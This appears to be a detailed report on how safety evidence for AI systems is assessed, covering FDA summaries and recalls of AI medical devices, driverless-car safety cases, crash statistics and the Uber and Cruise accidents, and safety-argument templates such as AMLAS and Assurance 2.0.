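A hospital considering the X-ray software can't read the company's submission, so it has to rely largely on the public summary. Among 1,227 AI devices up to July 2025, these summaries averaged 11.3 pages and ranged from 3 to 77, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 summaries and found that many omitted basic facts:

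| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 55.9% |
| Number of sites | 81.6% |
| Demographics of the patients | 95.5% |

Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300 people, and only six devices had a randomised trial. Most studies in this field measure whether the software reads an image correctly, rather than the more demanding question of whether patients do better as a result. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) puts the number of devices tested on patient outcomes at three.

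FDA's reviewers may have seen information missing from a summary, such as the number of sites, in a confidential attachment. Many of these devices also reached the market before eSTAR was compulsory, so their summaries are weak evidence of the form's effect. The 168 devices from 2024 are better evidence, though FDA had received some of those submissions before the deadline. Reporting of demographics had improved, but only 15.5% of the summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

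Longer summaries might not solve the problem. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that a summary can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders little information for judging fairness. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Thin validation and recalls

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. A recall can be a correction or a removal from the market. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. This association would be expected if weak evidence lets faulty devices through.

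Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls among 903 devices. Before statistical modelling, the recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those with missing information. Devices that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone, and such differences can distort the comparison. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the modelled risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% with missing information. The ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely.

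*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which uses the same 903 devices, found reported clinical studies for only 13 of the 43 that were recalled. Only four of those 13 studies included details of their design, so a reported study can still provide little usable evidence.

The evidence suggests that devices with limited validation are recalled more often, but doesn't establish that limited validation causes the recalls. Both recall analyses depend on what companies disclosed. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly, but widely sold products also have more users who might notice a fault. Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss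 of accuracy, because this isn't a reportable event. If the X-ray software gradually became less accurate after a hospital bought new scanners, there might never be a recall.

### Comparable files, but not necessarily strong ones

The form has made submissions more comparable and easier to check for completeness. It also lets properly prepared files skip an older acceptance review. FDA says reviews are more efficient as a result, but its eSTAR page doesn't give review times from before and after the change, so it is unclear how much time the form saves, if any.

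The form hasn't raised the standard of clinical evidence, and FDA didn't design it to. In a 510(k), a company can fill in every field and show that its device matches a predicate that itself had little clinical testing. Another company can then use the new device as its predicate, and the lack of clinical evidence carries over to the next device. Lee and colleagues propose prospective evaluation, or clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

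FDA says that the necessary evidence depends on the device and its risks, and that reviewers can request more than the form contains. The agency has also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real clinical use, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with questions about evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

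The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, replied to that paper in October in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports matching the evidence to how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lenient could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

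Better disclosure would cost companies much less than new trials. eSTAR can already generate the public 510(k) summary from the company's answers. FDA could add required fields for the sample size, number of sites and subgroup results, and copy the answers into the summary automatically. Companies could still submit small studies, but hospitals would be able to see the sample size.

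## Driverless cars: safety cases, road miles and two accidents

In the United States, makers of driverless cars have no equivalent of the FDA's form. They can follow a voluntary standard, UL 4600, which lists the topics a safety case has to address. The standard sets no pass marks, so a developer has to decide how safe is safe enough and persuade others to agree.

### UL 4600: topics for the argument

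Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation best known for certifying electrical goods, published the first edition of its *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* in 2020. The standard concerns the quality of the safety argument. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the work, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

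Much of the text consists of prompts, which remind developers of hazards, methods and evidence to consider. Some prompts are mandatory and others only recommended. An invented, simplified entry for a driverless taxi shows how a developer might respond to one:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Consider people who cross the road away from a marked crossing |
| Claim | The taxi avoids hitting them whenever braking in time could prevent it |
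| Argument | It detects people anywhere on the road, predicts their path even when unsure what they are, and brakes early enough |
| Evidence | 20,000 simulated crossings, 300 track tests with a moving dummy, and a check that the two agree |
| Defeater | Every dummy walked alone, and none pushed a bicycle |

An assessor can see from this entry whether the developer thought about the hazard and whether the evidence fits the claim. But UL 4600 doesn't specify how many track tests are enough. By the zero-failure formula, 300 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 1%, and a 1% rate would be alarming in a city where people step into the road all day. The simulated crossings therefore have to support most of the claim, and the assessor has to judge whether the simulator is good enough.

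The prompts can't cover everything either. According to the scope statement on GlobalSpec, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and developers should add items that suit their vehicle and ODD. A company can also treat the exercise as paperwork, a fault that the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod found in that aircraft's safety case.

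*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over more specialised standards. One of these, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, adds guidance for the AI parts of a road vehicle, including their training data. A developer could use ISO/PAS 8800 to build the safety argument for a pedestrian detector, then include that argument in the UL 4600 safety case for the whole taxi.

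### Why road miles are not enough

Many people would find a long record without a death more convincing than any written argument. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, calculated how long that record would have to be. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one trial, the formula gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

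A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even then, the result would show only that the cars are no worse than people, with 95% confidence. As with the truck recogniser, a car with half the permitted failure rate would usually fail the test. A test that allows one death would need about 435 million miles.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites two estimates of 5 billion miles, RAND's for a 20% improvement and Volvo's for a 50% improvement. It criticises these models for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. A better method makes the estimate more reliable, but deaths are still too rare for a small test fleet to measure.

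In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list, one contributor objects to assessing safety from miles alone. The contributor argues that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so assessors should ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already had. Salako and Zhao took this approach to software tests. It can reduce the miles needed, but only if the earlier confidence is justified, so the assessor still needs the safety case.

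### Simulation, scenarios and less severe crashes

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods as well. GlobalSpec lists their suggestions, which include simulators, scenario tests, mathematical models and pilot studies.

Scenario tests check whether a car can handle particular situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. These failures were found without putting the system on a public road. The same methods are less conclusive for a very good system, because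 its remaining failures may be in situations that nobody thought to simulate.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but a set of human crashes can't include mistakes that only software would make.

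Developers also count less severe crashes, because these happen often enough to measure. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. Driverless cars would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is lower. For crashes with any injury, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would be enough. But a car that avoids ordinary collisions very well might still have a rare fault that kills someone.

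### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't complete their test, because the miles include a fatal crash and cover many versions of the software. The crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo also says the miles are too few for a statistically significant result on deaths.

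For less severe outcomes the evidence is much stronger:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction, with approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The intervals are based on Waymo's crash counts and assume the human rates are exact. The first interval is wide because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

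The human crash rates are estimates, however. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. For the injury benchmark, it also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. They read operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers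 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two Waymo crashes.

In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo estimates that they have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used a wider urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's choice of streets is probably fairer to a taxi that works mostly in the busy centre, but it depends on more modelling. Waymo still had 90% and 76% fewer injury crashes in the two comparisons.

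Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people are there to be hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious crashes of several driverless operators and found an injury in 28% of them, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies to this kind of criticism that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good defence of Waymo's overall result, but it doesn't establish how much safer a passenger is.

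Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's record also doesn't apply to other companies. Those companies have to report crashes, but not miles, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that outsiders therefore can't work out how often their cars crash. For this reason, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats crash reports as a way to notice problems, and gives more weight to studies that also account for miles and driving conditions.

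Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares types of crash. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The comparison covers every company that files reports, but a company with a reassuring mix of crashes could still have far too many.

Waymo says it uses tests against acceptance criteria and a safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is ready for release. It doesn't use its road record for this. The public can check the crash record against federal data much more easily than it can check the release decision.

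### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle.
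- Over the next few seconds, the software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each switch it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent unnecessary hard braking.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded a warning and began to slow down.

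The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Investigators found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

A better evidence pack would probably have exposed this gap. An entry like the one in the table above would have required Uber to test how the car responded to such a person, and a track test using a dummy with a bicycle might have revealed the changing labels. The pack should also have listed the disabled emergency brake and the one-second delay, and explained why a single operator could adequately compensate for both. That would have been hard to argue, because people who watch a mostly reliable machine for hours tend to lose attention.

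The pack would not have stopped the operator from looking at the phone, which the NTSB listed first in its finding of probable cause. It would also have needed a reader with the power to refuse permission for the tests. The NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight, and the state had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before allowing tests. Uber could therefore have recorded the one-second delay and carried on driving.

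### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company tried to play the full video for regulators the next day. According to the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, connection problems interfered and no Cruise employee pointed out what had happened after the stop. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

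More road miles would have been an unreliable way to find the fault. When Cruise recalled its software, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then, so the chance of even one such collision was about 5% to 40%. A scenario test could have been much more efficient. If the safety case had covered what the car does after hitting someone, the team could have put a dummy under a stationary car and checked that the car stayed still. The team would still have had to think of that case, and no evidence pack would have prevented the first collision.

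The disclosure problem is harder to solve with a form, because NHTSA already had one. It combined set fields with a description in the company's own words, and such descriptions can mislead even when nobody intends to hide anything. Jang had a language model process operators' accounts of 26 crashes in which the point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party. The model identified the driverless car as the striking party in only seven.

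A required field for any movement after the first contact would have helped, because Cruise would have had to report the dragging or enter a false answer. A company could still answer falsely, so regulators would also need the original video and vehicle logs, ideally before the company chooses which parts to show them.

### The UN regulation

International rules now require a safety case, though they are not yet in force everywhere. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules for automated driving systems (UN News, 2026), in two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries, including the United States, that are under a separate 1998 agreement and must put the regulation into their own law.

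Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object. That can happen at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, so no manufacturer can obtain an approval under it in December 2026.

The other text depends on national governments to adopt it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline to adopt the rules if it gives its reasons. In January, the notice asked the US public about possible conflicts with existing safety standards. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* says Canada also has to implement the rules through domestic regulation.

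The main requirements are:

- a safety management system, covering the vehicle from development to use on the road, which auditors examine
- a safety case for the automated driving system
- evidence that the manufacturer's test tracks and simulators are credible
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service.

An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. Bennett Jones adds that the system can't rely on learning that changes its behaviour in real time, a restriction similar to EASA's for aircraft.

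According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters chose to rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Like UL 4600, the rules therefore leave much of the judgement to whoever reads the argument. Under Regulation 185, however, that reader is an approval authority, which can refuse to let the vehicle be sold. A lenient decision could also affect other countries, since they would normally accept the approval.

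Whether the authorities make similar decisions may depend on a guidance document that is still changing. In February, its drafters were discussing audit procedures and how much the safety case documents should cover, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that they had produced a revised version by September. Until they settle these points, a manufacturer preparing its first safety case will have to ask its approval authority what the documents should contain.

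## Safety-argument templates for machine learning

A manufacturer writing a safety case for a trained model can start from an argument pattern, a reusable outline with blanks for the details of one system. The University of York has published a detailed set of these patterns in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The guidance divides the work into six stages, and each stage ends when the team has filled in one pattern.

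### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It lists 34 artefacts. Six are blank argument patterns, six are the same patterns filled in, and the other 22 include requirements, data sets, logs, test results and the model.

| Stage | What the team does | Main artefacts | Top claim of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which safety requirements depend on the model | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component; requirements allocated to the component | The component meets the requirements allocated to it |
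| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets and has them checked | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results | The model satisfies the allocated requirements |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements with reasons; development, internal test and verification data; log of how the team made them | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | Model; development log; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
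| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently, or proves properties of it | Verification log and results | The model meets each safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests the whole system | Log of expected errors; operational scenarios; integration test results | The component still meets its requirements in the finished system |

The second stage involves some of the hardest judgements. Suppose a driverless car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. A model can't be tested against "correct position", so the team needs numerical targets. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with targets such as a position within 5 pixels of the true one and an accuracy of at least 93%, whatever the pedestrian's pose. The team would then have to explain why 5 pixels is close enough for the car to brake in time.

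The data stage uses the same three data sets as JSP 936 and the same four qualities: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. AMLAS adds that the verification team should try to make the model fail. The team might, for example, test it on foggy, icy roads with a car approaching on the wrong side, a combination that ordinary driving data would rarely contain. Complete coverage is usually impossible. A road-sign model that has to handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of obstruction already faces 16,856 combinations. The team may leave gaps but must identify them and explain why they don't matter.

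In the last stage, the team predicts the model's mistakes and decides how the rest of the system should respond. For example, if a pedestrian disappears behind a lamp post for a few frames, the car can keep treating the person as present. Uber's test car in Tempe did nearly the opposite when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

AMLAS has no pass marks, because the safety work on the whole system is supposed to set the acceptable level of risk. It also assumes that this earlier work allocated the right requirements to the model, so a team could complete all six patterns without mentioning a hazard that nobody had noticed. AMLAS includes the claim that the test platform is representative of the real one, but doesn't explain how to support that claim.

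*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using a delivery vehicle as the example, but leaves a trial on a physical robot for future work. In April 2026, a Thales engineer gave a talk on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS, according to UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026).

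### A completed pattern for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects an object on the road, and a camera model decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the safety cage, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published all 34 AMLAS artefacts for SMIRK in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They believe theirs was the first complete use of AMLAS that didn't involve any of its inventors.

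Their verification pattern, in simplified form, reads:

| Part of the pattern | Entry for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector meets its safety requirements, including correct detection in at least 93% of images within 80 metres |
| Independence | A log records how the team kept verification separate from development; simulated children appear only in the verification data |
| Method, with reason | Tests, because formal proof is less mature for a network this complex |
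| Results | Correct detection in 94.4% of 158,066 images within 80 metres |
| Sufficient test data | Images of men, women and children, walking and running, at different distances |
| Representative test platform | The simulator, which is the only place SMIRK operates |

The detector met all its requirements, and a reader can trace each claim to a file, but the same files also contain reasons for doubt. With the safety cage on, SMIRK missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians. Borg and colleagues report this weakness in their log of expected errors. It barely affects the main result because only 1,031 of the 208,884 verification images show a partly hidden pedestrian.

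Within 80 metres, the safety cage reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the extra misses were at close range, where a car has the least time to brake, and about 92% of them involved men. SMIRK missed 3.8% of the men in the verification data and 0.1% of the women. This difference is not listed in the published log of expected errors, but it can be calculated from the results table.

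The risk owner should also question two choices behind the numbers. The first is the 93% target, which comes from the AMLAS example, although the team says it validated the figure empirically. The second is the safety requirement, which is for SMIRK to start braking when a collision is imminent. SMIRK did this in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, but in two of them the car still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres away.

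Borg and colleagues conclude that even a very restricted ODD leads to a large safety case. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A real evidence pack needs to name who made each judgement, so that the risk owner can tell whether they were qualified to make it.

### Newer templates for other kinds of AI

AMLAS suits a component with a clear task and known right answers, but many newer systems have neither. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes templates for generative AI and agents in the claims, arguments, evidence style. Its four patterns cover abilities that developers discover only after training, evaluation without a correct answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

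The case study applies the approach to a system that helps a government evaluate tenders (companies' bids for public contracts). There is no reliable record of which company deserved to win, so a team could argue instead that the system is no worse than the officials who did the work before, if the team knows how often those officials made mistakes. If the system relies on another company's language model, that company may update the model without warning, and the team would have to repeat the comparison. The case study can show that the template fits a real system. Showing that it led to a better decision about the tenders would require a comparison with officials who decided without it.

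Another January 2026 case concerns a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulator in which AI agents learn to direct aircraft. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built the twin. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) are building an assurance case for the claim that it "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". AMLAS leaves this kind of argument undeveloped, but it matters because an agent's test results in the twin mean little if the twin is wrong.

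Most of the words in that claim need a definition before anyone can test it. Accuracy is how closely the twin's output matches recorded data, such as the paths that aircraft actually flew. Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the airspace, including whether anything is missing or physically impossible. The case covers airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet that controllers at one centre manage, and generally leaves out drones, helicopters and military flights. An agent's good performance in the twin would therefore not be evidence of how well it would handle aircraft landing at Heathrow.

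Keane and colleagues' case lists the evidence they still need and the thresholds it has to meet. They don't yet claim that the twin is good enough. The case leaves out safety because the twin is currently for research and training, but they acknowledge that safety would be critical if controllers used the twin to manage real flights. Like the Pentagon's decision support key, the unfinished case lets the team agree on thresholds before seeing the results.

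### The Nimrod objection

The main objection to all these templates is that people can complete them without thinking about the danger. For example, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a completed safety case, but on 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, blamed leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

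His 2009 review made these findings about the safety case:

- BAE Systems wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.
- It was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.
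- Those dangers included fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification for refuelling in flight. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* dates the design flaws to 1969, 1979 and 1989.
- The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.
- A person who was supposed to provide independent assurance signed off BAE Systems' reports without reading them, or approved others doing so, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*.

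*A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, published by Human Factors 101, describes the Nimrod safety case as having become a "documentary rather than analytical exercise". A better template might not have helped much, because the assessors could still have written under a heading for fuel leaks that the risk was acceptable. AMLAS would be vulnerable to the same failure because it takes the hazard analysis of the whole system as given.

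In the summary that Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case the best opportunity to find the flaws, and concluded that proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. The review didn't conclude that safety cases are useless. We also can't infer from one accident how often they fail, since nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case reveals a leaking pipe and engineers fix it.

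Some papers that propose patterns give similar warnings about their own work. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) stresses that its pattern is meant to support human judgement and that people shouldn't work through it mechanically. But a reader who sees only the finished document may be unable to tell whether people used judgement or just worked through the pattern.

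### Evidence that could have come out differently

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, respond to this problem with a stricter test for evidence. It isn't enough for evidence to fit a claim. It should also be less likely to appear if the claim is false. One measure they discuss, which comes from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

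Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. The weight is near 1 for evidence that strongly supports the claim, 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Engineers who already assume that an aircraft is safe might report no serious fire risk 95% of the time if it is safe and 90% of the time if it isn't. The weight of their report is then 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03. An inspection of the pipes might find no fuel near hot metal 90% of the time on a safe aircraft and 10% of the time on a dangerous one, which gives that finding a weight of 0.8. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise assessors to use rough ratings such as "low" and "high". The comparison is still useful because it prompts assessors to consider what the report would have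 contained if the aircraft had been dangerous.

If SMIRK had missed every partly hidden pedestrian in the verification data, its rate of correct detection within 80 metres would have fallen only from 94.4% to 93.9%, which still passes the 93% target. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that SMIRK can detect partly hidden pedestrians, and the assessor should ask for a separate result for these pedestrians, with its own target.

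Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be as close as possible to a proof. A team that argues its system is safe because all 12 hazards are controlled needs evidence that there isn't a thirteenth. This requirement addresses the gap that mattered most in the Nimrod case, but it is very hard to satisfy for a car on an open road. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some steps will fall short, as long as the team acknowledges this in the case and gives those steps special attention.

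They also recommend a systematic search for defeaters, and even a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. A defeater may directly contradict a claim, as a video of the car hitting a pedestrian would, or it may weaken the link between the claim and its evidence, as when the tests used an older version of the model. The people who wrote the safety case have an obvious reason not to look very hard for defeaters, so someone else should probably write the countercase.

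### Defeater cards

A team that finds defeaters also has to keep track of them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that teams document doubts inconsistently, and often lose the reasons for raising or dismissing them. They derived 16 criteria for a good record and arranged them under six questions. An invented card for SMIRK's safety cage might read:

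| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The safety cage rejects real pedestrians, as a comparison of results with and without it revealed |
| Who raised it? | An outside reviewer who has tested other vision models |
| When? | During verification of the first version |
| Where does it apply? | To pedestrians at close range, mostly men |
| Why does it matter? | It causes 2,762 extra misses where there is least time to brake |
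| How will the team deal with it? | Retrain the safety cage with more close-up pictures of men, then test it on new data; the doubt stays open until then |

The card could help an assessor two years later, when the people who trained the safety cage have left and somebody proposes to reuse it in another car. It would also have made the difference between men and women hard to overlook. But a team can only write a card about a doubt it has noticed. It could also fill 50 cards with minor doubts it has already resolved, giving the impression of a thorough search. Gohar and colleagues recognise the risk of gaming, and want each card to record how serious the doubt is and why anyone dismissed it.

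There is little evidence that either method improves judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby support Assurance 2.0 with reasoning and worked examples. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards in two case studies, which they describe as a demonstration of initial feasibility, with user studies still to come. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could plant ten known faults in a safety case, give it to two groups of assessors, one with the cards and one without, and count the faults each group found. Until someone publishes such a result, a risk owner can reasonably use both methods to prompt questions, but shouldn't treat a case as stronger merely because it follows one of them.

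### Whether two assessors would agree

Someone still has to decide whether a careful safety case is good enough. Two assessors could read the SMIRK files and disagree without either making a mistake. One might approve the detector because it met every requirement, and the other might refuse because it missed more than a fifth of the partly hidden pedestrians.

ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, discussed this problem at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. Adler and Klaes (2022) describe the results in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. They had proposed assurance cases because the usual safety standards for machinery don't fit machine learning. Those standards assign each safety function a level and list suitable engineering measures for that level. At the highest level, a function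 may fail no more than about once in 10,000 uses, but models for common classification tasks make a mistake between once in 10 and once in 1,000 uses.

An assurance case avoids setting a target that no model can reach, but the experts had no objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict. A framework from the UK organisation Zenzic sets out how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Techniques that calculate a confidence score for the whole argument don't solve the problem either. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on these techniques to decide whether to deploy critical systems.

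The templates differ in structure. Adler and Klaes favour one that begins with two claims about the model: that the team has reduced dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining failures are below a target rate. AMLAS organises its argument by stages of development. An assessor used to one structure could struggle to find the equivalent argument in the other. People who understand both safety engineering and data science are also extremely rare, so many assessors will have to rely on someone else to judge the parts outside their own field.

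These are expert opinions from a workshop discussion. Nobody there measured how often auditors disagree when given the same case, so the opinions don't show how large the problem is. That measurement would be especially useful to the Ministry of Defence, whose risk owners face the same problem under JSP 936.

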